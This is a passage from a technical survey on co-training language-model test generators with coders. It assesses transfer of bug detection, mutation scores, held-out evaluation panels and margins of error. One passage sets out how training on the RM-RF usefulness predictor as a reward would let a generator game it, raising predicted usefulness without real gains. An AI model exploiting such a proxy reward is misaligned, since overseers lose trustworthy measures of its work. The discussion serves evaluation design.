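| 1.5 billion, TACO | 20.52% | 21.45% | 22.13% |
| 7 billion, TACO | 35.35% | 36.09% | 36.43% |
| 1.5 billion, LiveCodeBench | 27.47% | 28.26% | 29.27% |
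| 7 billion, LiveCodeBench | 48.79% | 49.43% | 50.53% |

They present this as support for the role of $K$ in the bound. The scores move in the direction the bound predicts, but four times as many tests added less than two points in every row. For some problems, no number of tests would help because no candidate is correct. For others, the extra tests may repeat the same idea, which violates the independence assumption, or the margin may be negative.

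Like the detection rate, $\delta$ depends on the coder as well as the generator, because it is a minimum over the wrong candidates that one coder happened to produce for one problem. Suppose a generator can't see the programs and writes only valid tests, of which 60% catch bug A, 25% catch B, 10% catch C and 5% catch D. Then $\delta$ is 0.25 if the wrong candidates contain only A and B, but 0.05 if one candidate contains D.

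Sampling more candidates makes the second case more likely. If 5% of the coder's faulty solutions contain D, then D appears in 46% of sets with 12 wrong candidates and 71% of sets with 24. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the tests seldom catch.

The dependence goes further in TCS because the generator reads each candidate before it writes a test, so a different coder would change the tests as well as the programs being tested. Xu and colleagues note that their worst-case $\delta$ is conservative and offer a sharper bound with a separate rate for each wrong candidate. They say an average-case version would need an explicit distribution over candidate sets or wrong candidates, which they don't assume.

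## Do tests trained this way catch other programs' bugs?

Training curves don't show whether the tests catch other programs' bugs, so the evidence has to come from programs that the training run didn't produce. Tests from CURE, TCS and UTRL helped choose among other coders' solutions, and tests from Code-A1 helped train a new coder. But tests from a generator that had only learned to predict outputs more accurately would also have helped, and some of the other coders are closely related to the one used in training. Results on a benchmark of artificial bugs are more mixed.

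### CURE's tests on GPT solutions

In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model on solutions from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two smaller commercial OpenAI models that had no part in its training. For each problem, they selected the best of 16 solutions using tests from either the GPT model itself or the CURE model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

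| Coder and tests | LiveBench | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single attempt | 46.3 | 80.1 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, own tests | 55.4 | 81.5 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CURE's tests | 58.6 | 86.1 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 21.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, single attempt | 65.4 | 88.4 | 68.1 | 51.3 | 22.8 | 59.2 |
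| GPT-4.1-mini, own tests | 69.5 | 88.2 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 34.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, CURE's tests | 74.2 | 89.6 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 35.1 | 66.2 |

CURE's tests beat GPT-4o-mini's own tests by 5.5 points on average and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1.8. The advantage over GPT-4o-mini's tests is at least three points on every benchmark, so it is unlikely to be luck. The advantage over GPT-4.1-mini's tests depends heavily on LiveBench and averages only 1.1 points on the other four benchmarks. On CodeContests, it is two or three problems out of 200.

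These figures don't show how much of the advantage comes from co-training, because the CURE model reasons at length before it writes a test, while the GPT models answer without a long reasoning phase. The CURE model uses an average of about 1,600 to 4,700 tokens (word fragments), depending on the benchmark. A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-4B, the reasoning model that CURE started from. Wang and colleagues report that the trained model "consistently outperforms" it as a tester for the GPT models.

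The results for the 4-billion-parameter model's own solutions suggest that the difference may be small. Averaged over the five benchmarks, training raised the share of correct tests from 52% to 79%. Yet using the model's own tests to choose among its solutions improved on its single-attempt accuracy by 5.9 points after training, compared with 5.6 before. Perhaps the untrained model already wrote enough correct tests among its 16, or the additional correct tests mostly caught the same bugs. The comparison is rough because the trained model also wrote different, slightly better solutions.

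Wang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter model's tests as the only reward for training a separate coder, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for 150 steps. The coder improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. A test generator trained to catch one coder's mistakes can therefore provide the reward for training a larger coder, although both coders are Qwen models.

### TCS reads the other model's program

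Xu and colleagues sampled eight solutions per LiveCodeBench problem from several strong external models. They then selected among the solutions using either each model's own tests or tests from the 7-billion-parameter TCS model, and the TCS tests gave larger gains. They conclude that the generator has learned "broadly useful failure modes rather than only self-play artifacts".

The problems were also new to the generator, since they date from August 2024 onwards and its training problems are older. But in TCS the generator is given each candidate program before it writes a test for it. The result therefore shows that the generator can help find errors in unfamiliar programs when it has their code, but not that it would write the same tests from the problem statement alone.

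The prompt also adds some variety. For each test, the software randomly selects one of four types to request: basic, edge case, corner case (such as an empty collection) or performance. With eight candidates, any given type has a 90% chance of being requested at least once. The generator can therefore try empty inputs without having learned to do so from its partner's bugs.

Like CURE's comparison, the comparison with each external model's own tests doesn't isolate the effect of training. To do that, Xu and colleagues would have to run tests from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on the same external solutions. In a separate experiment, the trained TCS models were better at predicting the correct output for a given input. This skill makes tests more useful for checking any coder's solutions, whatever bugs appeared in the generator's training.

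### UTRL's evaluation stays mostly in the family

Lee and colleagues evaluated UTRL on 945 TACO problems. They used its tests to choose among 32 solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, larger relatives of the Qwen3-4B model that filled both roles in training. (*RM-RF* (2026), a paper on predicting the quality of tests without running them, calls the trained model "Qwen-3B", but Lee and colleagues name Qwen3-4B in both the preprint and the published version.)

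The UTRL paper reports that UTRL's tests improved selection accuracy 3.1 times as much as the untrained model's tests did. On Qwen3-8B's solutions, UTRL's tests gave 14.9% accuracy, compared with 13.7% for GPT-4.1's tests and 10.6% for GPT-4o's. The lead over GPT-4.1 is about 11 problems.

Differences of this size may not be reliable. On Qwen3-14B's solutions, the untrained Qwen3-4B's tests gave higher accuracy than GPT-4o's (13.4% versus 12.1%), but the solutions chosen with GPT-4o's tests passed more of the dataset tests on average (49.4% versus 45.9%).

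In their other evaluation, Lee and colleagues used a wider mix of programs, with 128 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o. They scored each solution with the generated tests and again with the dataset tests, then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of tests put the solutions in the same order. The correlation was higher for the trained generator than for the same model after supervised fine-tuning on the dataset tests.

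This is evidence that the generator can catch bugs outside one fixed set, but three of the four coders come from the Qwen3 family and one is the model that UTRL started from. Agreement with the dataset tests is also an imperfect goal, because a generated test that catches a bug the dataset tests miss lowers the score of a solution they rate highly, which can reduce the correlation.

Selection results have a similar limitation: they could understate how well a generator catches subtle bugs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests in benchmarks such as HumanEval and LiveCodeBench miss subtle faults. If a benchmark accepts a faulty solution, rejecting it in favor of a correct one does not raise the generator's score.

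### Code-A1's tests as a reward for a new coder

The Code-A1 researchers, Wang and colleagues, froze sets of generated tests and used each as the reward for training a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder.

| Source of the tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.42% | 60.87% | 29.34% | 51.21% |
| Untrained generator | 69.68% | 63.66% | 32.85% | 55.40% |
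| Generator with supervised fine-tuning only | 71.49% | 64.24% | 32.93% | 56.22% |
| Dataset tests | 71.15% | 63.30% | 34.23% | 56.23% |
| Code-A1 generator | 71.67% | 64.42% | 34.17% | 56.75% |

Code-A1's tests did best, but only by about half a point. The untrained generator's tests provided three quarters of the improvement, so most of it didn't depend on training the generator against a coder. The new coder also started from the same base model as the generator's training partner and probably made similar mistakes at first. *ATGen*'s experiment with a separate 3-billion-parameter coder is a stronger test of transfer, because its generator had trained on bugs from GPT-4o-mini.

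In the Code-A1 comparison, the untrained generator's tests trained the new coder almost as well as the dataset tests did, even though only about 16% of the generator's tests are correct on UnLeakedTestBench. If its tests were nearly that unreliable on the training problems, they would have penalised many correct solutions. Wang and colleagues probably corrected or discarded wrong expected outputs first, as they do in Code-A1's own training, though they don't say so. If they did, the differences in the table mostly reflect the choice of inputs, and the benefit of better inputs is at most about 1.4 points.

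### Better selection without wider coverage

A test generator can get better at selecting solutions without learning to catch any new kind of bug. Suppose a generator for the problem of finding the largest number always uses the input `[-5, -2]` but gives the right expected output a third of the time. After training, it gives the right output nine times out of ten. It now catches far more solutions that start `best` at 0, whichever model wrote them. But it still never catches a solution that returns the last number in the list, because -2 is both the last number and the largest.

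CURE's formula for the expected gain per test, $\mu$, shows how large this effect can be. Take the 14-billion-parameter model's rise in correct tests on LiveBench, from 27.8% to 73.3%, and suppose that faulty solutions passed 36.5% of valid tests and 9.1% of invalid ones throughout, as they did under the full reward. Then

$$\mu_{\text{before}} = 0.278 \times 0.635 - 0.722 \times 0.091 \approx 0.11$$

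$$\mu_{\text{after}} = 0.733 \times 0.635 - 0.267 \times 0.091 \approx 0.44$$

The expected gain quadruples, although the valid tests are no better at catching bugs than before.

Improved validity is still useful, and it carries over to other coders because a test's validity doesn't depend on who wrote the program. But a reward for correct expected outputs can improve validity without training on a coder's mistakes, as in Stage 1 of TCS. Better selection among GPT's solutions therefore doesn't show that the partner's mistakes taught the generator to look for a wider range of bugs.

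Researchers can measure how well a generator chooses inputs, separately from how well it predicts outputs, by taking the expected outputs from the reference solution and counting how many faulty programs the inputs expose. *ATGen* and Liang et al. both report this figure for their own pools of faulty programs. The CURE and TCS experiments on external models report only selection accuracy, which depends on both skills.

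### Artificial bugs in UnLeakedTestBench

Mutation scores avoid the problem of related coders because no coder wrote the bugs. The Code-A1 paper reports them for 10% of UnLeakedTestBench at all three model sizes. Its self-play baseline trains one model to write both solutions and tests, and hides the solutions from the model when it writes tests. In the table, mut@1 and mut@5 are the mutation scores for one and five samples, and the combined score multiplies the share of correct tests by mut@5.

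| Size and training | Correct tests (pass@5) | mut@1 | mut@5 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 16.29% | 17.10% | 22.30% | 3.63 |
| 1.5 billion, fine-tuning only | 14.76% | 14.53% | 29.45% | 4.35 |
| 1.5 billion, self-play | 23.39% | 14.82% | 28.91% | 6.76 |
| 1.5 billion, Code-A1 | 27.05% | 17.31% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
| 3 billion, untrained | 20.93% | 28.35% | 42.55% | 8.91 |
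| 3 billion, fine-tuning only | 23.51% | 26.77% | 36.29% | 8.53 |
| 3 billion, self-play | 29.64% | 29.66% | 50.92% | 15.09 |
| 3 billion, Code-A1 | 30.86% | 26.44% | 49.56% | 15.29 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 28.73% | 30.36% | 51.25% | 14.72 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuning only | 28.72% | 31.33% | 50.85% | 14.60 |
| 7 billion, self-play | 35.13% | 31.42% | 55.57% | 19.52 |
| 7 billion, Code-A1 | 37.15% | 35.50% | 53.14% | 19.74 |

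Code-A1 raises mut@5 by 1.9 to 7.0 points over the untrained models, with gains at every size. This is the best evidence that its training improves detection of bugs that the co-trained code model didn't write. However, Code-A1's generator goes through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuned baseline is that starting point, reinforcement learning lowered mut@5 by 3.0 points at the smallest size and raised it by 13.3 and 2.3 points at the other two.

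Self-play has a higher mut@5 than Code-A1 at all three model sizes, by 2.5, 1.4 and 2.4 points. But Code-A1 writes correct tests more often, which gives it a slightly higher combined score. At 7 billion parameters, for example, its share of correct tests is 5.7% higher in relative terms and its mutation score is 4.4% lower, so the product of the two is about 1% higher. The combined score alone therefore doesn't show that Code-A1 has the lower mutation score.

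At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Code-A1 detects more of the changes than self-play with one sample but fewer with five. Repetitive tests would produce this pattern, because each additional test would catch much the same changes as the last. For example, every test that Code-A1's generator wrote for `threeSum` has repeated values. The 3-billion-parameter models don't fit the pattern, though, because Code-A1 detects fewer changes than self-play with one sample and gains slightly more from the extra samples.

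### How much weight can the mutation scores bear?

Wang and colleagues don't report how many functions are in their 10% subset or how much the scores vary between runs. Suppose the subset has 400 functions and the mutation score varies between functions with a standard deviation of 40 points. Each average would then have a standard error of 2 points, about as large as the differences between Code-A1 and self-play. If the two methods were equally good, self-play would still score higher at all three sizes one time in eight. Removing the Mistake Book changed mut@5 by 1.0 point, half the standard error supposed here.

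The paper also doesn't describe the benchmark prompt, which could favour either method. In training, the Code-A1 generator's prompt includes a program labelled "Buggy Code" for it to break, while the self-play model's prompt includes only the problem. A benchmark prompt with no program would therefore be unlike the ones the Code-A1 generator was trained on. If the prompt instead included the correct function, it would be unlike the self-play model's training prompts, and the Code-A1 generator might write tests for a bug that isn't there.

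The gap could also come from how the benchmark calculates mutation scores, because it counts only valid tests. If it averages only over functions for which a generator wrote a valid test, each generator's average covers a different set of functions.

Suppose two generators attempt 100 functions, and a valid test from either one detects 40% of the changes to a simple function and 10% of the changes to a hard one. The first generator writes valid tests for 20 simple functions and 3 hard ones, so its mutation score is 36%. The second writes valid tests for the same 20 simple functions and 7 hard ones, and scores 32%. The second generator looks worse at detecting changes only because it can test more hard functions.

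In this example, the combined score correctly ranks the more capable generator higher, at 8.7 against 8.3. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to multiply the two measures, although a rise in validity can also hide a real loss of detection. Comparing mutation scores only on functions where both generators wrote valid tests would show whether detection had fallen.

### Hiding the program from Code-A1

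If reading the coder's solutions made the generator too specialised, hiding them should raise its mutation score. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run without the candidate program, which also produced a weaker coder, the score fell instead:

| Training at 1.5 billion parameters | Generator sees the program | Correct tests (pass@5) | mut@5 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | yes | 27.05% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
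| Code-A1, program hidden | no | 23.77% | 23.52% | 5.59 |
| Self-play | no | 23.39% | 28.91% | 6.76 |

Code-A1 with the program hidden writes correct tests about as often as self-play, but self-play's mutation score is 5.4 points higher. Neither generator sees the program, so something else must explain self-play's lead, if it isn't noise. This is evidence against the idea that reading the partner's code harms general testing skill.

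One possible cause is that self-play trains the same model to write tests and solve the problems, which may make it better at identifying where programs go wrong. Code-A1 trains its generator only to write tests. Another possible cause is the range of programs that each test suite runs on. In self-play, every suite runs on all eight solutions to a problem, whereas in the full version of Code-A1 each suite runs only on the solution in its prompt. Training against eight programs may favor suites that cover different bugs.

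Researchers could separate these explanations by running each of Code-A1's suites on all eight solutions while keeping two models, and by running each self-play suite on only one solution. The published ablation varies only whether the generator sees the program. It also uses a single model size, so a 2.9-point drop doesn't settle the question.

The choice of base model may matter more than any of these differences. Wang and colleagues ran the CURE models on the same benchmark, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model had a mut@5 of 57.73%, higher than CURE's 14-billion-parameter model (53.27%) and the 7-billion-parameter Code-A1 model (53.14%). They attribute the 4-billion-parameter model's strength in writing tests to its long reasoning. This model is good at finding bugs its partner didn't write, but without a score for untrained Qwen3-4B, it isn't clear how much of that skill comes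 from co-training.

### How far do different coders' bugs overlap?

A test generator trained to catch its partner's mistakes will probably catch some bugs in other programs too, because many mistakes come from the problem itself. For example, a person or a model can write code that fails when every number in a list is negative. Code models are also likely to make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same public code, and models in one family share even more of their training.

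The size of this effect depends on how similar the coders' error distributions are. Let $s_b$ be bug $b$'s share of the partner's faulty solutions and $t_b$ its share of another coder's. Their overlap is

$$O = \sum_b \min(s_b, t_b)$$

which is 1 if the two coders make the same mistakes equally often and 0 if they have no mistakes in common. If the generator is equally likely to catch a given bug in either coder's programs, its detection rates on the two coders can differ by at most $1-O$.

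In the table, the partner makes bugs A to D in the same proportions as in earlier examples. The relative is another model from the partner's family, and the outsider makes mostly different mistakes.

| | Partner | Relative | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug A | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Bug B | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Bug C | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Bug D | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Overlap with the partner | 100% | 90% | 35% |
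| Caught by tests for A and B | 85% | 80% | 20% |

A suite that tests for A and B loses only 5 points on the relative but 65 on the outsider, the most the overlap allows. A suite that covers all four bugs would lose nothing on either. Evaluating on closely related coders, as UTRL mostly does, therefore can't distinguish a specialised generator from a general one.

The CURE, TCS and Code-A1 papers don't measure how much the bugs of different coders overlap. The closest indirect evidence is Jangra and Muresan's finding that pooling solutions from 24 models gave less variety than prompting one model for varied solutions. This suggests that different models often choose similar algorithms, which would expose them to similar bugs. In the TCS paper, tests from a separately trained generator provided most of the gain on a coder it hadn't trained with. That result is also consistent with coders sharing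 bugs, although both models started from the same base.

Measuring directly how much different coders' bugs overlap would take faulty solutions from several coders to the same problems, and a large set of valid tests to run on them. Solutions that fail the same tests probably have similar bugs. Counting the problems that two coders both fail wouldn't be enough, because their bugs may be unrelated. In `threeSum`, for example, one solution might return the same triplet twice while another uses the same list element twice.

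## How can test quality be followed while detection is the reward?

Other code models may make few of the co-trained coder's mistakes, so a team that trains on the detection reward also has to score its generator on a held-out panel, a fixed collection of faulty solutions from outside the training run. The logged detection rate can change because either the generator or the coder changed. Scoring saved versions of the generator against saved versions of the coder in a grid can show which one caused the change.

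### Validity and detection, side by side

At each checkpoint, the generator should write the same number of tests for the same held-out problems. The team then reports both the share of tests that are valid and the share of the panel's faulty solutions that the valid tests reject.

Multiplying the share of valid tests by the share of wrong programs caught hides trade-offs between them, as in the combined score that Wang and colleagues report for Code-A1. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a larger trade-off in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*. With the open model DeepSeek-V3, a method taken from LiveCodeBench produced 46.6% valid tests, which caught 58.8% of the wrong programs. He and colleagues' method produced 63.5% valid tests, which caught 49.4%. The product is higher for He and colleagues' method, at 0.31 against 0.27. But both methods can use a correct program to filter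 out invalid tests, so the LiveCodeBench method is probably the better choice because it catches more wrong programs.

One reference solution isn't enough to judge validity, because it may return an answer for an input the problem forbids. Luo and colleagues ran each test on eight correct programs and accepted it only if all eight passed it. They chose these programs from the fastest submissions, since slow correct programs can time out on large inputs and make valid tests look invalid. The CodeContests+ system by Wang and colleagues uses a separate agent to validate test cases.

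The number of tests has to stay fixed across checkpoints, because detection rises steeply with it and a checkpoint that only wrote more tests would look much better. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found that the open model Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8% of wrong programs with one input per problem and 95.7% with 20.

Tests with a high average detection rate can also miss some wrong programs on most problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures the share of problems on which a suite rejects every known wrong program. The paper's SAGA method, which shows a model both correct and incorrect human solutions, caught 90.6% of wrong programs with 50 tests per problem, but it caught all of them on only 32.6% of the problems.

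### What belongs in the panel

The panel's problems must stay out of the training set. Its faulty solutions should come from several model families, human programmers and mutation tools. Even models from different families may make mistakes that are more like each other's than like people's. When Ma and colleagues plotted error patterns, the models' mistakes clustered tightly, while human mistakes were spread widely. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data also missed bugs in human-written code far more often than bugs in model-written code.

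The team should report results for each source separately. A single average would depend on how many programs came from each source, and it could hide that a generator had improved at catching Qwen's mistakes but not people's.

Large collections also contain many copies of the same mistake. Luo and colleagues remove them by recording which existing tests each wrong program fails. In this example from their paper, 1 means that the program fails the test:

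| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs 2 and 3 fail the same tests, so one of them is redundant. The matrix has rank 3, so three of its rows are linearly independent and the others are linear combinations of them. Luo and colleagues keep as many programs as the rank and choose the set whose failures overlap least. An exact search would be too large, so their algorithm starts from random sets and swaps programs in and out until no swap reduces the overlap.

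The rank also limits how many tests a suite needs. Three independent columns determine all the others, so a program that passed those three tests would pass every test. Three tests are therefore enough to catch all four programs, and in this example Tests 3 and 4 are enough on their own.

On 100 problems, tests that Claude 4 wrote with the LiveCodeBench method caught nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but just over 50% of those Luo and colleagues selected. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem inflated scores as much as the full set did. Part of the drop occurred because Luo and colleagues also discarded the programs that were easiest to catch, those that failed more than 80% of the existing tests.

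A panel of distinct bugs doesn't estimate how many ordinary mistakes a generator would catch, because it gives a rare bug the same weight as a common one. To estimate that too, a team can also score the generator on a random sample of faulty solutions. The selection also can't distinguish two bugs that make the same existing tests fail.

### Results by kind of bug

Yang and colleagues break their results down by how each program failed. In this comparison, the model saw the faulty program and wrote one input to expose it:

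| Failure | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| Crash | 38.7% | 37.4% |
| Time limit exceeded | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Memory limit exceeded | 22.3% | 31.4% |
| All programs | 43.8% | 35.0% |

The larger model leads by nearly nine points overall but does worse on time and memory limits. These categories are coarse. In `threeSum`, returning a triplet twice and using one list element twice both count as wrong answers, but they need different tests. Grouping programs by the tests they fail gives a finer breakdown. Someone can read a few programs from each group to name the bug.

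### Existing collections of faulty programs

A team can take human mistakes from four existing benchmarks of generated tests instead of collecting them from scratch. In one of these, from *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model has to write a program that produces test inputs. Two of the four benchmarks are called TCGBench.

| Benchmark | Problems | Wrong human programs | Result |
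|---|---|---|---|
| TestCase-Eval, Yang and colleagues | 500 | 200 per problem | best model exposes 43.8% with one targeted input; human experts 93.3% |
| TCGBench, Cao and colleagues | 208 | 5 per problem | most models expose fewer than 60% at the first attempt |
| TCGBench, Ma and colleagues | 1,840 | about 37 per problem | SAGA catches 90.6% on a recent subset of 270 problems |
| TC-Bench, Luo and colleagues | 877 | 9,347 in total | best method catches 63.0% |

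The percentages can't be compared across benchmarks, because the benchmarks differ in how they choose programs and how many tests they allow. The percentages also come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do, though the benchmark programs are still useful.

TestCase-Eval fits the co-training systems best because its two tasks give the model the same information those systems do. The fault coverage task provides only the problem, as in CURE and UTRL, while the fault exposure task adds a faulty program, as in TCS and Code-A1. In both tasks the model writes only test inputs, so a team would have to evaluate expected outputs itself. The human score is rough because it comes from two experts on 20 problems.

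Cao and colleagues' collection is useful for studying subtle bugs because each wrong program passes at least 60% of the original tests. But it includes only problems that OpenAI's o1-mini solved at the first attempt, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

All four collections contain only human mistakes, so the team has to add model-written solutions. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) does this with little work, by sampling ten solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder and treating those that fail the benchmark's tests as faulty. A panel for Code-A1 would also need solutions from other model families, because Code-A1's own models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

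Results on contest problems are also weak evidence about larger software projects. *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) collects 746 test-writing tasks from the histories of open-source Java projects. A generated test succeeds if it passes on the new version of the code and fails on the old one. The best of four agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.5% of the tasks. These tasks measure whether a test detects a change in behaviour, since the old version isn't necessarily faulty.

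### How precise is a detection rate?

If a panel has $n$ independent faulty solutions and the generator catches a share $p$ of them, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 solutions and a rate near 0.5, this is 4.9 percentage points either way. But solutions to the same problem aren't independent. If the generator misreads a problem, it will probably miss most of the faulty solutions to it. With $m$ solutions per problem and an average correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the panel is worth only

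$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent solutions. The table assumes $\rho = 0.3$, which a team would replace with an estimate from its own results.

| 400 faulty solutions from | Effective number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 problems, 1 each | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 100 problems, 4 each | 211 | ±6.8 points |
| 40 problems, 10 each | 108 | ±9.4 points |
| 20 problems, 20 each | 60 | ±12.7 points |

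Adding problems therefore reduces the margin of error more than adding solutions per problem. Under the same assumption, all 100,000 programs in TestCase-Eval are equivalent to about 1,650 independent ones, which gives a margin of 2.4 points. Using four programs per problem would give 3.0 points with 2% of the runs.

Ma and colleagues apply the same formula to tests. If each random test has a 20% chance of catching a bug and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only ten independent ones. By their approximation, the detection rate then levels off at about $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

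Comparing two checkpoints on the same panel is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose that, out of 400 independent solutions, the new generator catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 14 that the old one caught. Its detection rate is 4 points higher, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different panels would give a margin of 6.9 points, which is larger than the improvement.

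Breakdowns by kind of bug are much less precise. If 40 of the 400 solutions share one kind of bug, the margin of error for that kind is at least 15 points when the detection rate is near 0.5. The generator's sampling also adds noise. Yang and colleagues found that fault coverage varied more between runs than fault exposure did, so a team should sample several suites per problem and average the results.

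### Filling in the checkpoint grid

To build the grid, the team saves both models at regular intervals and samples solutions from every saved coder on the same held-out problems. It keeps the solutions that fail the strictest tests available. Every saved generator then writes its own tests, and the team runs those tests against every coder's faulty solutions.

In this example, the coder makes bugs A to D, then fixes A by checkpoint 2 and B by checkpoint 3. The left half of the table gives assumed catch rates for each bug. The right half gives the resulting detection rates against the coder at each checkpoint and against a panel with equal numbers of each bug.

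| Generator | A | B | C | D | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 10% | **52%** | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 51% | **53%** | 23% | 40% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 20% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 36% | 59% | **57%** | 45% |

The logged rates, in bold on the diagonal, rise by only 5 points.

Only the generator changes within each column; the coder stays the same. Coder 3's column rises from 17% to 57%, which is a large real gain. Coder 1's column falls from 52% to 36% because the generator has largely stopped catching bug A. If every column rises together, more valid tests are a likely cause, and the separate validity figures can confirm it.

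Only the coder changes across each row. The first generator's detection rate falls from 52% to 17%, so the later coders' bugs are harder for it to catch. Part of this comparison reflects the problems themselves, because a better coder fails on fewer and harder ones. Restricting the row to problems that every saved coder sometimes gets wrong removes part of this effect, but it also leaves out the easier problems.

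The panel shows that the last generator is the best of the three overall, despite its losses on A. A team that mainly wants to check the current coder would also choose it. A team that expects A to return could mix some of coder 1's faulty solutions back into training.

The number of test suites needed depends on whether the generator reads the program being tested. Suppose there are five checkpoints of each model, 200 problems, four faulty solutions per problem from each coder checkpoint and ten tests per suite. Testing every generator checkpoint against every coder checkpoint takes 200,000 test runs in either case. A generator that is given only the problem writes 1,000 suites across its five checkpoints and reuses each one on all 20 faulty solutions to that problem, while one that reads each program writes 20,000.

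### Is mutation score a cheap substitute?

A mutation tool needs only a correct program, so a team can produce thousands of faulty versions without collecting anyone's mistakes. Some will be realistic. For example, deleting the statement in a correct `threeSum` solution that skips repeated values can recreate the bug of returning the same triplet twice.

But mutants use the same algorithm as the program they are made from, so they don't include bugs that only occur in other algorithms. Making mutants from several correct solutions with different algorithms would reduce this problem.

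Some edits also leave the program's behavior unchanged. In `largest`, replacing `>` with `>=` gives the same answer on every list, so no valid test can detect the change. If one mutant in ten is like this, a perfect suite scores 90%. This ceiling doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints on the same mutants, but it makes the score misleading as an absolute measure.

The evidence that mutation scores track real faults is weaker than their popularity suggests. *RM-RF* describes a higher score as typically a sign of stronger tests, and cites a system at Meta that used mutants to guide test writing. Engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests, many of which raised the mutation score without covering new lines. That is a good reason to prefer mutation score to line coverage, but engineers' acceptance of a test doesn't show that it catches real bugs.

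A team with a panel of human and model mistakes can check whether mutation score tracks detection for its own generator by ranking checkpoints on both measures. The comparison needs a fixed number of tests and checkpoints with similar validity, because larger suites and more valid tests raise both scores. If the rankings agree, the team can use mutation score for frequent checks between full panel runs.

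### Predicting the score without running the tests

RM-RF is a language model trained to replace mutation testing. It takes the source file, the existing tests and a new test, and predicts whether the new test will run correctly, cover more lines and raise the mutation score. The researchers built a dataset of 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go and labelled them by running the tests. Their 22-billion-parameter version made all its predictions in under three hours, whereas building the projects and running everything took several days.

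The accuracy is modest. The best version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1 on the validation set. On tests that other models had written for a separate set of projects, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, depending on the programming language and what it had to predict.

*RM-RF* also compares the predicted share of useful tests with the share that proved useful when run. For GPT-5, the figures are close, at 33% predicted and 36% measured. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they are 27% and 8%. Even a close match can result from errors that happen to cancel out. For GPT-OSS-120B, the overall figures are 29% and 30%, but the prediction was 16 points too low in Go and 16 points too high in Java.

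Across the six models compared, the measured share ranges from 8% to 36%, but the predicted share ranges only from 16% to 33%. A team that used these predictions to track training could therefore miss much of a real improvement or decline.

Using the predictor as a reward would make it worse as a monitor, because training would favour tests that it wrongly labels as useful. Suppose that 10% of a generator's tests are useful, and the predictor labels 80% of those and 20% of the rest as useful. It then labels 26% of all tests as useful, but only 31% of those are. If the generator learned to write only tests that get this label, with the same proportion of them correctly labelled, the predicted share of useful tests would rise to 100% while the real share rose to 31%. The real share would be lower still if useless tests that get the label are easier to write than useful ones.

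Running a test doesn't have this weakness, since a test can't make a program fail by looking thorough. RM-RF suggests using its model as a reward but doesn't try it. It is safer to use the model to choose which tests to run first, and to keep checking its predictions by running a random sample of the others.

### When the panel wears out

Choosing checkpoints by their panel score makes the panel a target, even if none of its programs are used in training. The highest score is partly luck, so it tends to be too high, as with the logged rate. Choosing prompts or reward weights by the same panel adds to this bias.

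The remedy is a second panel that nobody looks at until the choice is final. Splitting the solutions between two panels reduces precision, since the margin of error is 3.5 points for one panel of 800 independent solutions but 4.9 points for each panel of 400. If the team looks at the second panel's results, dislikes them and changes the training, that panel has started to influence decisions and will eventually need replacing.

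Panels become less informative as models improve. With 20 inputs per problem, Qwen3-32B already catches 95.7% of the wrong programs in TestCase-Eval, compared with 97.2% for the human experts, so that measure can show little further progress. Public problems can also end up in the training data of newer base models, which may then memorize good tests for them.

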